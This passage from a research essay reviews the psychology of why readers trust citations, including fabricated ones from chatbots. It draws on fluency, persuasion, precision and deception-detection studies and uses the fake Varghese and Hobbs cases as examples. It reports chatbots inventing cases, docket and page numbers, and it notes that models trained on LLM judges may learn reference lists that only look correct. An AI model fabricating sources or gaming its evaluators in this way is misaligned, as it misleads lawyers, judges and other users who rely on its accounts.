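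Unkelbach also found that participants who had learned to distrust clear print began to distrust repeated statements too. Schwarz is sceptical, citing later work in which such learning did not transfer beyond the original setting and kind of fluency. How people interpret ease also depends on the question they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repeated information can seem more fake as well as more true.

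Readers of citations get almost none of the feedback that Unkelbach's participants had. Someone who accepts an invented reference usually never finds out.

### One fake among forty genuine citations

How easy a text feels depends partly on what surrounds it. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue that changes in ease, or departures from what a person expected, affect judgment more than the level of ease. People notice changes, and changes are more likely to be informative.

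They describe an experiment in which high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only if the statements just before them had a different contrast. (This is the experiment that Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce.) In another, repeated statements seemed truer when mixed with new ones, but not when participants saw only repeated statements. This would also explain why Dechêne and colleagues found a bigger gap within a session than between sessions, since new statements may lose credibility next to familiar ones. Ye and colleagues could not confirm that the mixture matters. The effect of repetition was 0.38 when each participant saw both new and repeated statements and 0.17 when separate groups saw them, but only five results came from separate groups, so the comparison is very imprecise.

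Suppose a reference list has forty genuine entries and one fake, all about equally easy to read. If Wänke and Hansen are right, being easy to read won't make the fake more credible, because the other entries are just as easy. But a reader who already presumes that the entries are real will question one only if something about it stands out, and a fake that reads like the others doesn't.

A fake citation could still seem more credible if it were easier to read than the entries around it. This is plausible in computer science, where real titles often begin with coined names such as "MuSR" or "AugMix", so a fake title made of stock phrases may be the easiest to read in the list. The opposite could happen in a field with plain titles, where a fake title containing an odd coined name would stand out.

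A chatbot's answer doesn't appear in a long list of other items, so the reader's expectations may matter more. In an experiment that Wänke and Hansen describe, people read real and invented words aloud and said which they had seen earlier. They were especially prone to "recognise" invented words like "phrawg", which look awkward but sound like a real word. Ordinary words were easier to read, but people expected them to be. A lawyer who has searched for hours without finding a helpful precedent, and then receives one that fits perfectly, might feel a similar surprise, though relief would explain the lawyer's acceptance just as well.

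### Smooth prose and long explanations

Chatbots usually give citations inside a fluent explanation, which may influence readers more than the citation does. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

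Participants may have treated the length of an explanation as a sign of knowledge or care. Fluency is a less likely cause, because long explanations take more effort to read than short ones. Judging by length would be reasonable with human experts, who tend to run out of things to say about subjects they don't know, but a language model can write three paragraphs in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to express more or less certainty, in line with the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, so they were paying attention to the wording as well as the length.

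If Schwarz is right that a feeling loses its influence once people know its cause, readers who know that a model wrote a passage might discount how smoothly it reads. This is harder with a legal brief or a manuscript, where nothing shows which sentences a chatbot wrote.

### Applying this to fabricated citations

None of these experiments asked people whether a cited source exists. The table sets the features of fabricated citations beside the closest evidence.

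| Feature | Why it may feel easy or convincing | Closest evidence | Status for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar party names, as in *Brown v. Colvin* | Easy to pronounce, and perhaps already known | Newman and colleagues: 55% of claims judged true with easy names, 50% with difficult ones | Inferred |
| Prominent authors | Specialists have read the names many times | Repetition of whole statements, not of names | Inferred |
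| Titles made from a field's usual words | Every phrase is familiar | Ye and colleagues: repetition works even when the wording changes, if the meaning stays | Inferred |
| A holding that the argument leads the reader to expect | The context has prepared the reader for it | Predictable sentence endings are easier to process and can distort memory | Inferred, and from memory tasks instead of judgments of truth |
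| A long explanation around the citation | Length may suggest knowledge | Steyvers and colleagues: more confidence without more accuracy | Tested on chatbots' answers, inferred for citations |

The inference about expected holdings is the weakest. Bruce Whittlesea showed in 1993 that "boat" is easier to process after "The stormy seas tossed the", and that this ease can lead people to misjudge how the word relates to a list they saw earlier. A legal argument may prepare a reader for a particular holding in the same way. But a reader who expects a holding usually also agrees with it or wants it to be right, so an experiment would have to separate these influences before anyone could attribute the reader's belief to fluency.

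Ease of reading may also affect belief less in practice than in the laboratory. Researchers choose trivia that people can't judge, so that about half will say "true" and a slight nudge can change the answer. A reader of a published reference list is already almost certain that each source exists, so ease of reading can add very little to that belief. It can have a larger effect on an author who is still deciding whether to use a chatbot's reference, since that author may have real doubts.

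*Mata* shows that smooth reading isn't always necessary, since the lawyers filed the garbled *Varghese* excerpt anyway.

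## The presence and number of citations

Readers can see that a claim has a citation without opening the source. In *The citation effect* (2017), Putnam and Phelps asked participants to rate how likely trivia claims were to be true, some with an in-text citation and some without. Across six experiments, citations raised belief by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.20). This is about the same as the effect of clear print in Reber and Schwarz's study, and about a third of the effect of repetition.

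Most readers can't tell from a name and a date whether the source supports the claim. If citations still make claims more believable, readers are probably using them as a shortcut. Psychologists have two closely related theories of when people do this.

### Weighing arguments or counting them

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely more on peripheral cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most readers fall between these two extremes.

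Shelly Chaiken drew a similar distinction in her heuristic-systematic model, but she gave more attention to the rules of thumb behind the cues, such as "experts are usually right". In the model, people think only until they are as confident as they want to be, and how confident they want to be depends on what is at stake. On this view, a citation can make a reader confident enough to stop early, with almost no effort.

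Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of the number of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They gave 168 students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some of the students would have to take the exam, while others would not because it would be introduced too late to affect them. The unaffected students agreed more when they read nine arguments, even if the arguments were weak. Quality mattered more to the affected students, who agreed more after reading nine strong arguments than three strong ones, but less after reading nine weak arguments than three weak ones.

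This doesn't apply directly to citations, where the number of citations would be the cue and the support they give would be the quality. The students had the arguments in front of them, so anyone who cared enough could see that they were weak, but a citation's quality is not visible on the page. Even a judge who has every reason to care and thinks hard about *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* has to look it up to discover that it doesn't exist.

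The main criticism of both models is that one route is enough. Kruglanski and Thompson argued in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people draw conclusions from them in the same way. Earlier experiments had usually paired short, simple cues with long, difficult arguments, so the apparent difference between routes could have been a difference in difficulty. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about a speaker's expertise long and complicated, it had more influence on people who were motivated to read it. Critics also complain that the elaboration likelihood model is hard to refute, because it allows the same feature to be a cue, an argument or a bias on the reader's thinking.

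Their single-route account fits citations fairly well. A reader may reason that people who cite a source usually have one, so a claim with a citation is probably sound. This is an ordinary inference from evidence, but it fails with chatbots because a chatbot can cite a source without having one.

### Adding citations to a chatbot's answers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in square brackets. Participants saw a citation's web address only if they moved the mouse over its number. Depending on the version, the addresses came from a Google search for the answer's text or at random from earlier participants'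 questions.

On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation added roughly 0.15 standard deviations, and four more added almost nothing. The statistical tests somewhat overstate the certainty of these differences, because they treat the 3,040 ratings as independent even though each participant gave about ten.

The results for random citations are harder to interpret. In Ding and colleagues' main analysis, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their only direct comparison of random citations with no citations was limited to answers whose citations a participant had checked, and it showed no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

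The lower ratings for random citations are also odd, because hardly anyone could tell them apart from valid ones. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. If the checked answers alone produced the 0.27-point gap, participants would have had to rate those with random citations about 2.7 points lower. They rated them only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap is probably a chance difference between the people in the two groups.

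Even the 9.77% overstates how much people checked, since hovering over a citation number reveals the page's address but not its content. Some hovers may have been accidental, which would help explain why 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations made at least one "check", compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. People who checked trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, though a bad link could also create doubt. Uncovering a random citation did not make participants trust the chatbot's later answers less.

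Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with clickable links. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime. One group saw the answers with reference links, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale.

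Links raised the average of these ratings by 0.091 points, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI. Small as it is, the effect was about twice as large as the difference between telling people that an answer came from AI and telling them that it did not. (Highlighting the passages that the AI was unsure of reduced trust.)

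For seven of the questions, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the answer with one bad link, and each participant in the links group saw some of these versions. The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

This result applies only to answers with one bad link among working ones. Five of the seven bad links were broken, and the other two led to irrelevant pages. For the irrelevant links alone, the uncertainty interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.14 to +0.12 points, so the experiment could have missed a loss of trust larger than the whole benefit of having links. The estimate for broken links is more precise and suggests that one broken link removes at most a little more than half of that benefit. The experiment doesn't show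 what would happen if every link in an answer were false.

Bad links most likely made so little difference because few people opened them. Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, including those on the rating scales, so they can't say how often people followed a link. Participants who were shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link in that answer had no detectable effect either.

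Some of the differences between participants fit the two-route models. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology, who may have been less able to judge the answers themselves. But links also raised trust more among Democrats than Republicans, and a difference in ability doesn't obviously explain that.

### What users vote for

People who use chatbots often choose between answers instead of rating them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models that can search the web, and vote for the better one. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

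To find out which features go with winning, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + γd))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two models, and d is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, put on a common scale. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the models are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit in the number of citations, a coefficient of 0.209 gives the answer with more citations a 55% chance of winning.

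For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Users apparently gave an answer nearly as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for one that supported the claim.

Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, which can contain more claims and therefore more citations of both kinds. An answer with many citations may also come from a model that searched more thoroughly. Some of the "irrelevant" citations led to pages on a closely related subject, or to pages from which the model had drawn a slightly overstated conclusion. A user would have to read such a page carefully to notice the problem.

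Visitors preferred answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media slightly more often than the number of citations alone would predict, and preferred those that cited Wikipedia slightly less often. The Wikipedia result may have more to do with the questions than with Wikipedia's reputation, since an encyclopedia is a poor source for very recent events, such as last night's sports results.

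### Researchers as judges

A similar website for scientific questions produced different results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered most of the evidence in *SciArena* from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. (This is not the team that audited 111 million references.) Both models in each contest received the same 30 passages from real papers and had to write an answer that cited them.

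The table compares the two websites. Each percentage is the chance that an answer wins if it has one more unit of the feature and the two models are otherwise equal. I converted the published coefficients to percentages using the formula above, and the scales may not match exactly.

| Feature | Search Arena, general users | SciArena, mostly researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
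| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), together with contradicting ones |
| Length of answer | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The number of citations hardly mattered to the researchers, and citations that failed to support the answer counted against it. But Yilun Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so the category's coefficient could be negative because researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations, even if they didn't notice irrelevant ones.

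Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, so their results are not independent of that study. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they calculated as

diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but still a diversity of 2, whereas eight different papers would give it a diversity of 3.

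An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The researchers may have disliked repetition rather than long reference lists, because when two answers are equally diverse, the one with more citations mostly repeats the same sources. This would also explain why the number of citations had a slightly positive coefficient in the original analysis and a negative effect in this one.

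Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, where the judges had PhDs or were studying for them. Some answers had citation numbers with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Readers can spot mismatches without opening a source, so the result shows that they dislike visible errors but doesn't show that they check whether the sources exist.

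Developers also use language models as judges to compare and train models, and these judges' preferences differed from people's. All four that Hou and colleagues tested on the SciArena questions preferred diverse citations more strongly than people did, and none clearly penalised mismatched numbers. When the researchers changed the publication years in a reference list or scrambled the words in its titles, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, it fell by only 2 to 4 points, but the judges could not open the pages. Training a model on the preferences of judges like these could teach it to write reference lists that look right, with little pressure to make the links correct.

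### When sources help people disagree

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured what people did with an answer as well as what they thought of it. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each one, they saw an answer from a supposed AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. All the links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages.

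| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but people who saw links without an explanation still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

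When there was no explanation, participants opened at least one link for about 28% of the answers. Those clicks could be enough to produce the whole improvement. Suppose people who didn't click would have accepted 78.2% of wrong answers with or without links. Those who clicked would then have to accept about 42% for the overall figure to fall to 68.2%. That is plausible, since a page with the population figures answers the question about Brazil. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it.

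Links also had the effect that the other experiments found. Participants rated the justification for a wrong answer at 3.90 out of 7 when it had links and 2.81 when it had none, even though they followed the answers with links less often. They were also more confident in their own final answers. They wanted to ask a follow-up question after 47.1% of the wrong answers with links, compared with 65.3% of those without, which fits Chaiken's idea that people stop once they feel confident enough. But they spent half a minute longer on wrong answers that had links, so they did not simply stop reading.

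One participant wrote that when Theta gave sources, "I felt the answers were more credible". Others saw an answer without sources as a warning, and 29 people said they had rejected answers for that reason.

### Why the results differ

The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that much of the conflict between studies comes from measuring different things. Links made wrong answers look better justified, but also made people less likely to follow those answers. A study that asked only for ratings would have reported that links make people too trusting, much as both Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral did. An answer only has to look good to be rated higher, but decisions can change if even a minority of readers open the source and find the right answer.

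The kind of question matters too. Li and Aral's participants could also open the links, but they were reading about disputed policies, and no single page settles whether gun control reduces crime. They also had no reason to find out, since they were asked only for their opinion. Kim and colleagues asked questions with right answers that a reader could look up in a minute.

| Study | Who judged | Faulty citations | Effect of the fault |
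|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Online participants | Addresses of unrelated pages, hidden until the mouse passed over them | Less trust than with valid citations, perhaps by chance |
| Li and Aral | US adults | One broken or irrelevant link per answer | None detected |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Visitors asking their own questions | Pages that do not support the claim | Irrelevant citations did almost as well as supporting ones |
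| Yilun Zhao and colleagues | Mostly trained researchers | Papers that do not support the answer | Lower chance of winning |
| Hou and colleagues, ResearchQA | PhD-level judges | Numbers that don't match the reference list | Lower chance of winning |
| Kim and colleagues | US adults | None, only wrong answers with good sources | Not tested |

Expertise may explain some of the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, because a researcher may already know a cited paper and recognise that it deals with something else. But the researchers also had training, and the citations they saw were all to scholarly papers that a search system had selected for the question. Nobody has given specialists and non-specialists the same answers with the same faulty citations, so how much of the difference expertise explains is unknown. Expertise also does not fully protect readers, because sources that only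 seem to support an answer can mislead physicians too.

Access to sources helps readers only if they use it. The judges in both of Hou and colleagues' collections could consult the cited papers, but their votes don't show how often they did. A researcher who votes against an answer with irrelevant citations may have opened the cited papers, or may have noticed that the answer was vague or wrong.

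None of these studies tested a full set of invented sources. The broken links in Li and Aral's experiment come closest, since they look normal until someone clicks them. The benefit Kim and colleagues found depends on sources that contain the correct answer, and a fabricated citation has no such source.

Printed briefs and manuscripts often have no links, so their readers are closer to the participants in Putnam and Phelps's experiments, who had only a name and a date. But judges and reviewers expect a citation for almost every important claim, so having one does little to make a claim stand out. A missing citation would attract attention, as it did when people rejected Theta's answers for having no sources. A fabricated citation may therefore get a claim past a reader mainly by avoiding the suspicion that a missing one would raise.

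## Exact numbers and specific details

ChatGPT gave the fabricated case *Varghese* a starting page, 1339 of volume 925, and a docket number, 18-13694. Readers may take such exact numbers as a sign that the writer had consulted the case.

### Why an exact number sounds informed

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people expect speakers to cooperate. A cooperative speaker is relevant and clear, says only what they know to be true, and gives as much information as the listener needs but no more. On this view, a friend who says she will arrive in two hours hasn't misled anyone if the drive takes two and a half. If she says 115 minutes, you assume she has a reason to be so exact, and you worry when she is half an hour late.

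That example comes from *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), in which Zhang and Schwarz tested whether people reason like this. They asked 90 students for the earliest and latest dates on which a construction project might finish. The students allowed a window of 140 days when the announced duration was "1 year", 105 days when it was "12 months" and 84 days when it was "52 weeks".

The wording also affected choices. Eighty-four people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike. When battery life was given in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 120 minutes", over one that lasted longer. When battery life was given in hours, only 26% chose the cheaper device, now described as lasting "up to 2 hours".

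In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer compared how people respond to exact and round numbers. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 187 students read other people's supposed answers to ten questions and judged those who gave answers like "2,611 miles" more confident than those who gave ones like "2,600 miles". In a second study, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience, and preferred advisers who had suggested figures like $63 over those who had suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that these participants were judging how confident people seemed, which is not the same as expertise.

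Still, the inference is partly justified. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise estimates tend to be more accurate. Precision was informative about accuracy even when people had also stated their confidence.

### When precision stops helping

If listeners reason as Grice thought, an exact number should impress them only when the speaker seems to know the subject and to be honest. Zhang and Schwarz told 128 people that a new car would reach the market in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the news came from the company's chief research officer, participants expected a delay of 17.6 months with the first wording and 9.6 with the second. When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the wording made no significant difference. (The contrast between the two sources was itself only marginally significant for these estimates, at p = 0.08.)

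A smaller experiment, with 65 people, gave clearer results. When a power company with a good reputation promised to restore electricity within "4 days", participants estimated a 43% chance that it would finish a day early, compared with 17% when it promised "96 hours". The wording had no such effect when the company had a record of falsifying its accounts.

By this logic, a chatbot's page numbers should impress readers who think it looks cases up. Steven Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a super search engine, so he had more reason to trust its page numbers than someone who knew it generated them without looking cases up.

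Experts can also find a number too exact. In a study by Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), *The too-much precision effect*, German car mechanics and car salespeople imagined buying a used Peugeot and named the most they would pay. The table gives the averages.

| Seller's asking price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
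| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same, with reasons for the exact figure | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The mechanics, who rarely negotiate sales, would pay more as the price became more exact. The salespeople would pay less once the price included cents, apparently because they thought a competent seller wouldn't name such a price. This drop disappeared when the price came with a short explanation that mentioned an expert's appraisal and a scratched mudguard. Loschelder and colleagues found similar patterns among estate agents and jewellers.

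Judges and reviewers are unlikely to react to page numbers in this way. Cents look odd in the price of a car because car prices are usually rounded, but page numbers in citations are always exact.

The same fact makes it harder to apply the other experiments to citations. Zhang and Schwarz's speakers chose to say "52 weeks" when they could have said "1 year", so listeners could read something into the choice. But a lawyer who cites a printed decision has to give the volume and page. Readers probably infer more from an exact number when the writer could have left it out, as with a page reference after a loose paraphrase.

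### Exact numbers from machines

In the closest experiment on computer-generated numbers, precision slightly reduced belief. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, had 3,422 American adults use a mock website that told them their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site assigned the results at random, ranging in precision from 2% to figures such as 2.133%. The share of participants who found their result highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher for the whole number than for the decimals. The number of decimal places explained only about 0.3% of the variation in belief.

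This may be because nobody can know a person's risk of cancer to a thousandth of a percent. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", under which speakers lose credibility if they make exact predictions about things nobody can calculate. A page number is different because anyone with the book can know it exactly.

Exact numbers are also harder to read than round ones, as *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* notes. If ease of reading makes text more believable, a citation should be slightly less believable because of its numbers, whereas Grice's reasoning predicts that the numbers make it more believable.

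People don't need exact figures to be persuaded, either. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical advice, sometimes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. In all but one study, participants were at least as likely to follow the advice when it included the interval. Citations can't express uncertainty this way, because a page number has no margin of error.

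Research on language models has dealt more with whether their figures are right than with whether readers believe those figures. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) warns that models sometimes cite the right dataset but give the wrong figure. In its example, a model puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, notes that people usually take a number like 50 as approximate and one like 52 as exact. An invented 6.3% might therefore look better researched than an invented 6%, but neither paper tests this.

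Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether page numbers, dates or docket numbers make readers more likely to believe a citation.

### Trivial details in testimony

Details that aren't numbers can also persuade. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Brad Bell describes the second of his 1989 experiments with Elizabeth Loftus. Students read a summary of a criminal trial in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. Depending on the version, the defence witness remembered that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items, 47% of students voted to convict if the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did if she named the sweets and the drink.

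When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail made no significant difference. Bell thinks the students used the detail to compare the witnesses' memories, and assumed that someone who remembered the groceries would also remember the face. That assumption may be wrong, because in a 1981 study he cites, people who identified a culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details. Bell also says the effect is unreliable, since four of his later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a person seemed.

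There was a similar imbalance in *Mata*, where Avianca could say only that it had not found *Varghese*, while Mata's lawyers produced a text full of details. Judge Castel could ask the Eleventh Circuit's clerk whether the case was real, so he didn't have to weigh one against the other.

### More detail, less probability

Adding details to a description can never make the whole description more likely to be true. This is the conjunction rule:

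P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a claim can't make it more probable. The claim that the Eleventh Circuit decided a case called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is at least as probable as the claim that it did so in a decision starting on page 1339 of volume 925, because the second can be true only if the first is. If a writer gets each field of a citation right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, a citation with five fields is entirely correct only about 90% of the time. Oppenheimer makes the same point about financial advisers, telling InvestmentNews that "it's easier to be wrong, the more specific you are".

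People often judge a detailed event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. Professional forecasters also thought a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely when the question included a Russian invasion of Poland.

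Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, attribute this to the fact that an added detail can make a better story. For example, a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive makes the case more coherent but less likely to be true. They considered whether participants were picking the more informative statement, as Grice's maxims might encourage, but the error also appeared in bets, where being informative earns nothing. With a die that had four green faces and two red ones, 63% of people preferred to bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red-green over the same sequence without its last green, even though the shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one does.

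In these experiments, a detail raised belief when it helped explain an event or fit a person's character. The flood seemed likelier because an earthquake could cause it. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, people thought a woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but almost nobody made this error without the description of her student activism. A page number doesn't explain anything or fit anyone's character, so the experiments give little reason to expect it to make a case seem likelier. A detail that suits the argument is more likely to do so, such as the bankruptcy in *Varghese*, which Mata's lawyers needed.

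### Detail that a reader can check

The overbooked flight in the *Varghese* excerpt makes the case sound real but gives a reader little to look up. Anyone with access to the court's records can check the docket number, though it adds nothing to the story.

A reader can trust a citation because it has a docket number without breaking the conjunction rule. The rule compares the probabilities of two descriptions, while the reader is judging whether a case is real given that someone wrote this description of it. The docket number's value as evidence depends on its diagnosticity, or how much more often writers give one for a real case than for an invented one.

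If honest writers supply docket numbers and liars avoid them, a docket number is good evidence that the case exists, even before anyone looks it up.

Human liars tend to avoid details that can be checked. They want to give plenty of detail to sound honest, but any fact an investigator can check might expose them. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, asked 38 people to write a truthful or false account of half an hour of their recent activities. The liars gave as many uncheckable details as the truth-tellers but fewer checkable ones.

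Later work found the same pattern. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 results and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues found a difference of 0.42 with 1,532 participants. Some early estimates were too high. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated an experiment that had found a difference of 1.14 and got 0.50.

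All of this research concerns people who knew they were lying and had reason to fear a check. A chatbot's fabricated citation may involve no such person, because the lawyer who files it may believe the case is real. The citation can therefore consist almost entirely of checkable details.

### Testing one citation number by number

*Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, one of the three invented cases in the Arizona disability brief, had more exact details than most. The table shows what each part may suggest to a reader and how to test it.

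| Part | What it may suggest | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs | A real person appealed | Search the court's records by name, which may turn up other people called Hobbs |
| CV-20-00613 | A civil case filed fairly early in 2020, because the court numbers cases as they arrive | Enter the number in PACER, the federal courts' online records system, and compare the parties |
| PHX | The case belonged to the Phoenix office | The court's website confirms that the office exists |
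| MTL | The writer saw which judge had the case | The website confirms that Michael T. Liburdi is a judge there, but only the docket shows whose case it was |
| 21 July 2021 | The writer saw the date on the decision | A calendar shows that this was a Wednesday, but only the docket shows what the judge did that day |
| 2021 WL 3082823 | The writer found the decision on Westlaw | Enter the number in Westlaw, which requires a subscription |

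The details that are quickest to check are the least useful. A reader could confirm the office, the judge and the day of the week in *Hobbs* within a couple of minutes. The citation might then seem more credible, although none of those details shows that the case exists.

Looking up the docket number takes a few more minutes and an account with PACER, which charges small fees. The search helps only if the reader also compares the case names, because an invented number can belong to a different case, as the one in *Varghese* did.

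But the numbers also made *Hobbs* easy to disprove. If the brief's author had written only that a judge in Phoenix had ruled this way, Judge Bachus would have had no citation to look up.

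## Page design and typography

Readers see how a page looks before they read any name or number on it, so a brief laid out like other court filings, or a chatbot's answer with neat headings and bullet points, may gain some trust before they reach a citation. Early research on websites, which seemed to show that appearance matters a great deal, mostly measured what people noticed or liked.

### What people noticed on websites

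In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people to choose the more credible of two live websites on the same subject, such as health or finance. Participants mentioned the design, including layout, fonts and colours, in 46.1% of their 2,440 comments. They mentioned the accuracy of the information in only 14.3%.

Fogg's theory is that a feature affects credibility when people notice it and judge it to be good or bad. The comments show what people noticed, but not how much it changed their choice. Anyone comparing two unfamiliar sites can see at once that they differ in color, but finding out which is more accurate takes research. People may also misreport their reasons. In a poll that spring, Americans had called privacy policies vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1% of the comments mentioned one.

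Design mattered less to people who knew the subject. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts assessed some of the same sites. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, lists the experts' criteria by frequency, and design comes sixth, behind factors such as the site's name and the source of its information.

Gitte Lindgaard and colleagues showed in 2006 that people form a stable opinion of a homepage's looks within 50 milliseconds. Participants' ratings of pages shown for 50 milliseconds closely matched ratings of the same pages shown for 500 milliseconds. But the experiment measured visual appeal, so it doesn't show that people believed the attractive pages. Lindgaard's group later asked about trustworthiness after 50 milliseconds too, according to Human Factors International. That is too little time to read a paragraph, so even a consistent trust rating is only a first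 impression, which reading the page may change.

### A newspaper quiz in six typefaces

The filmmaker Errol Morris tried to measure the effect of typography on belief. In July 2012 he posted a quiz on the *New York Times* website that supposedly revealed whether readers were optimists or pessimists. According to Design Observer, they read a short introduction about the chance of an asteroid hitting the earth, then a passage from a book by the physicist David Deutsch. They said whether they agreed with Deutsch and how confident they were. Each reader saw the passage in one of six typefaces, including Baskerville, Helvetica and Comic Sans.

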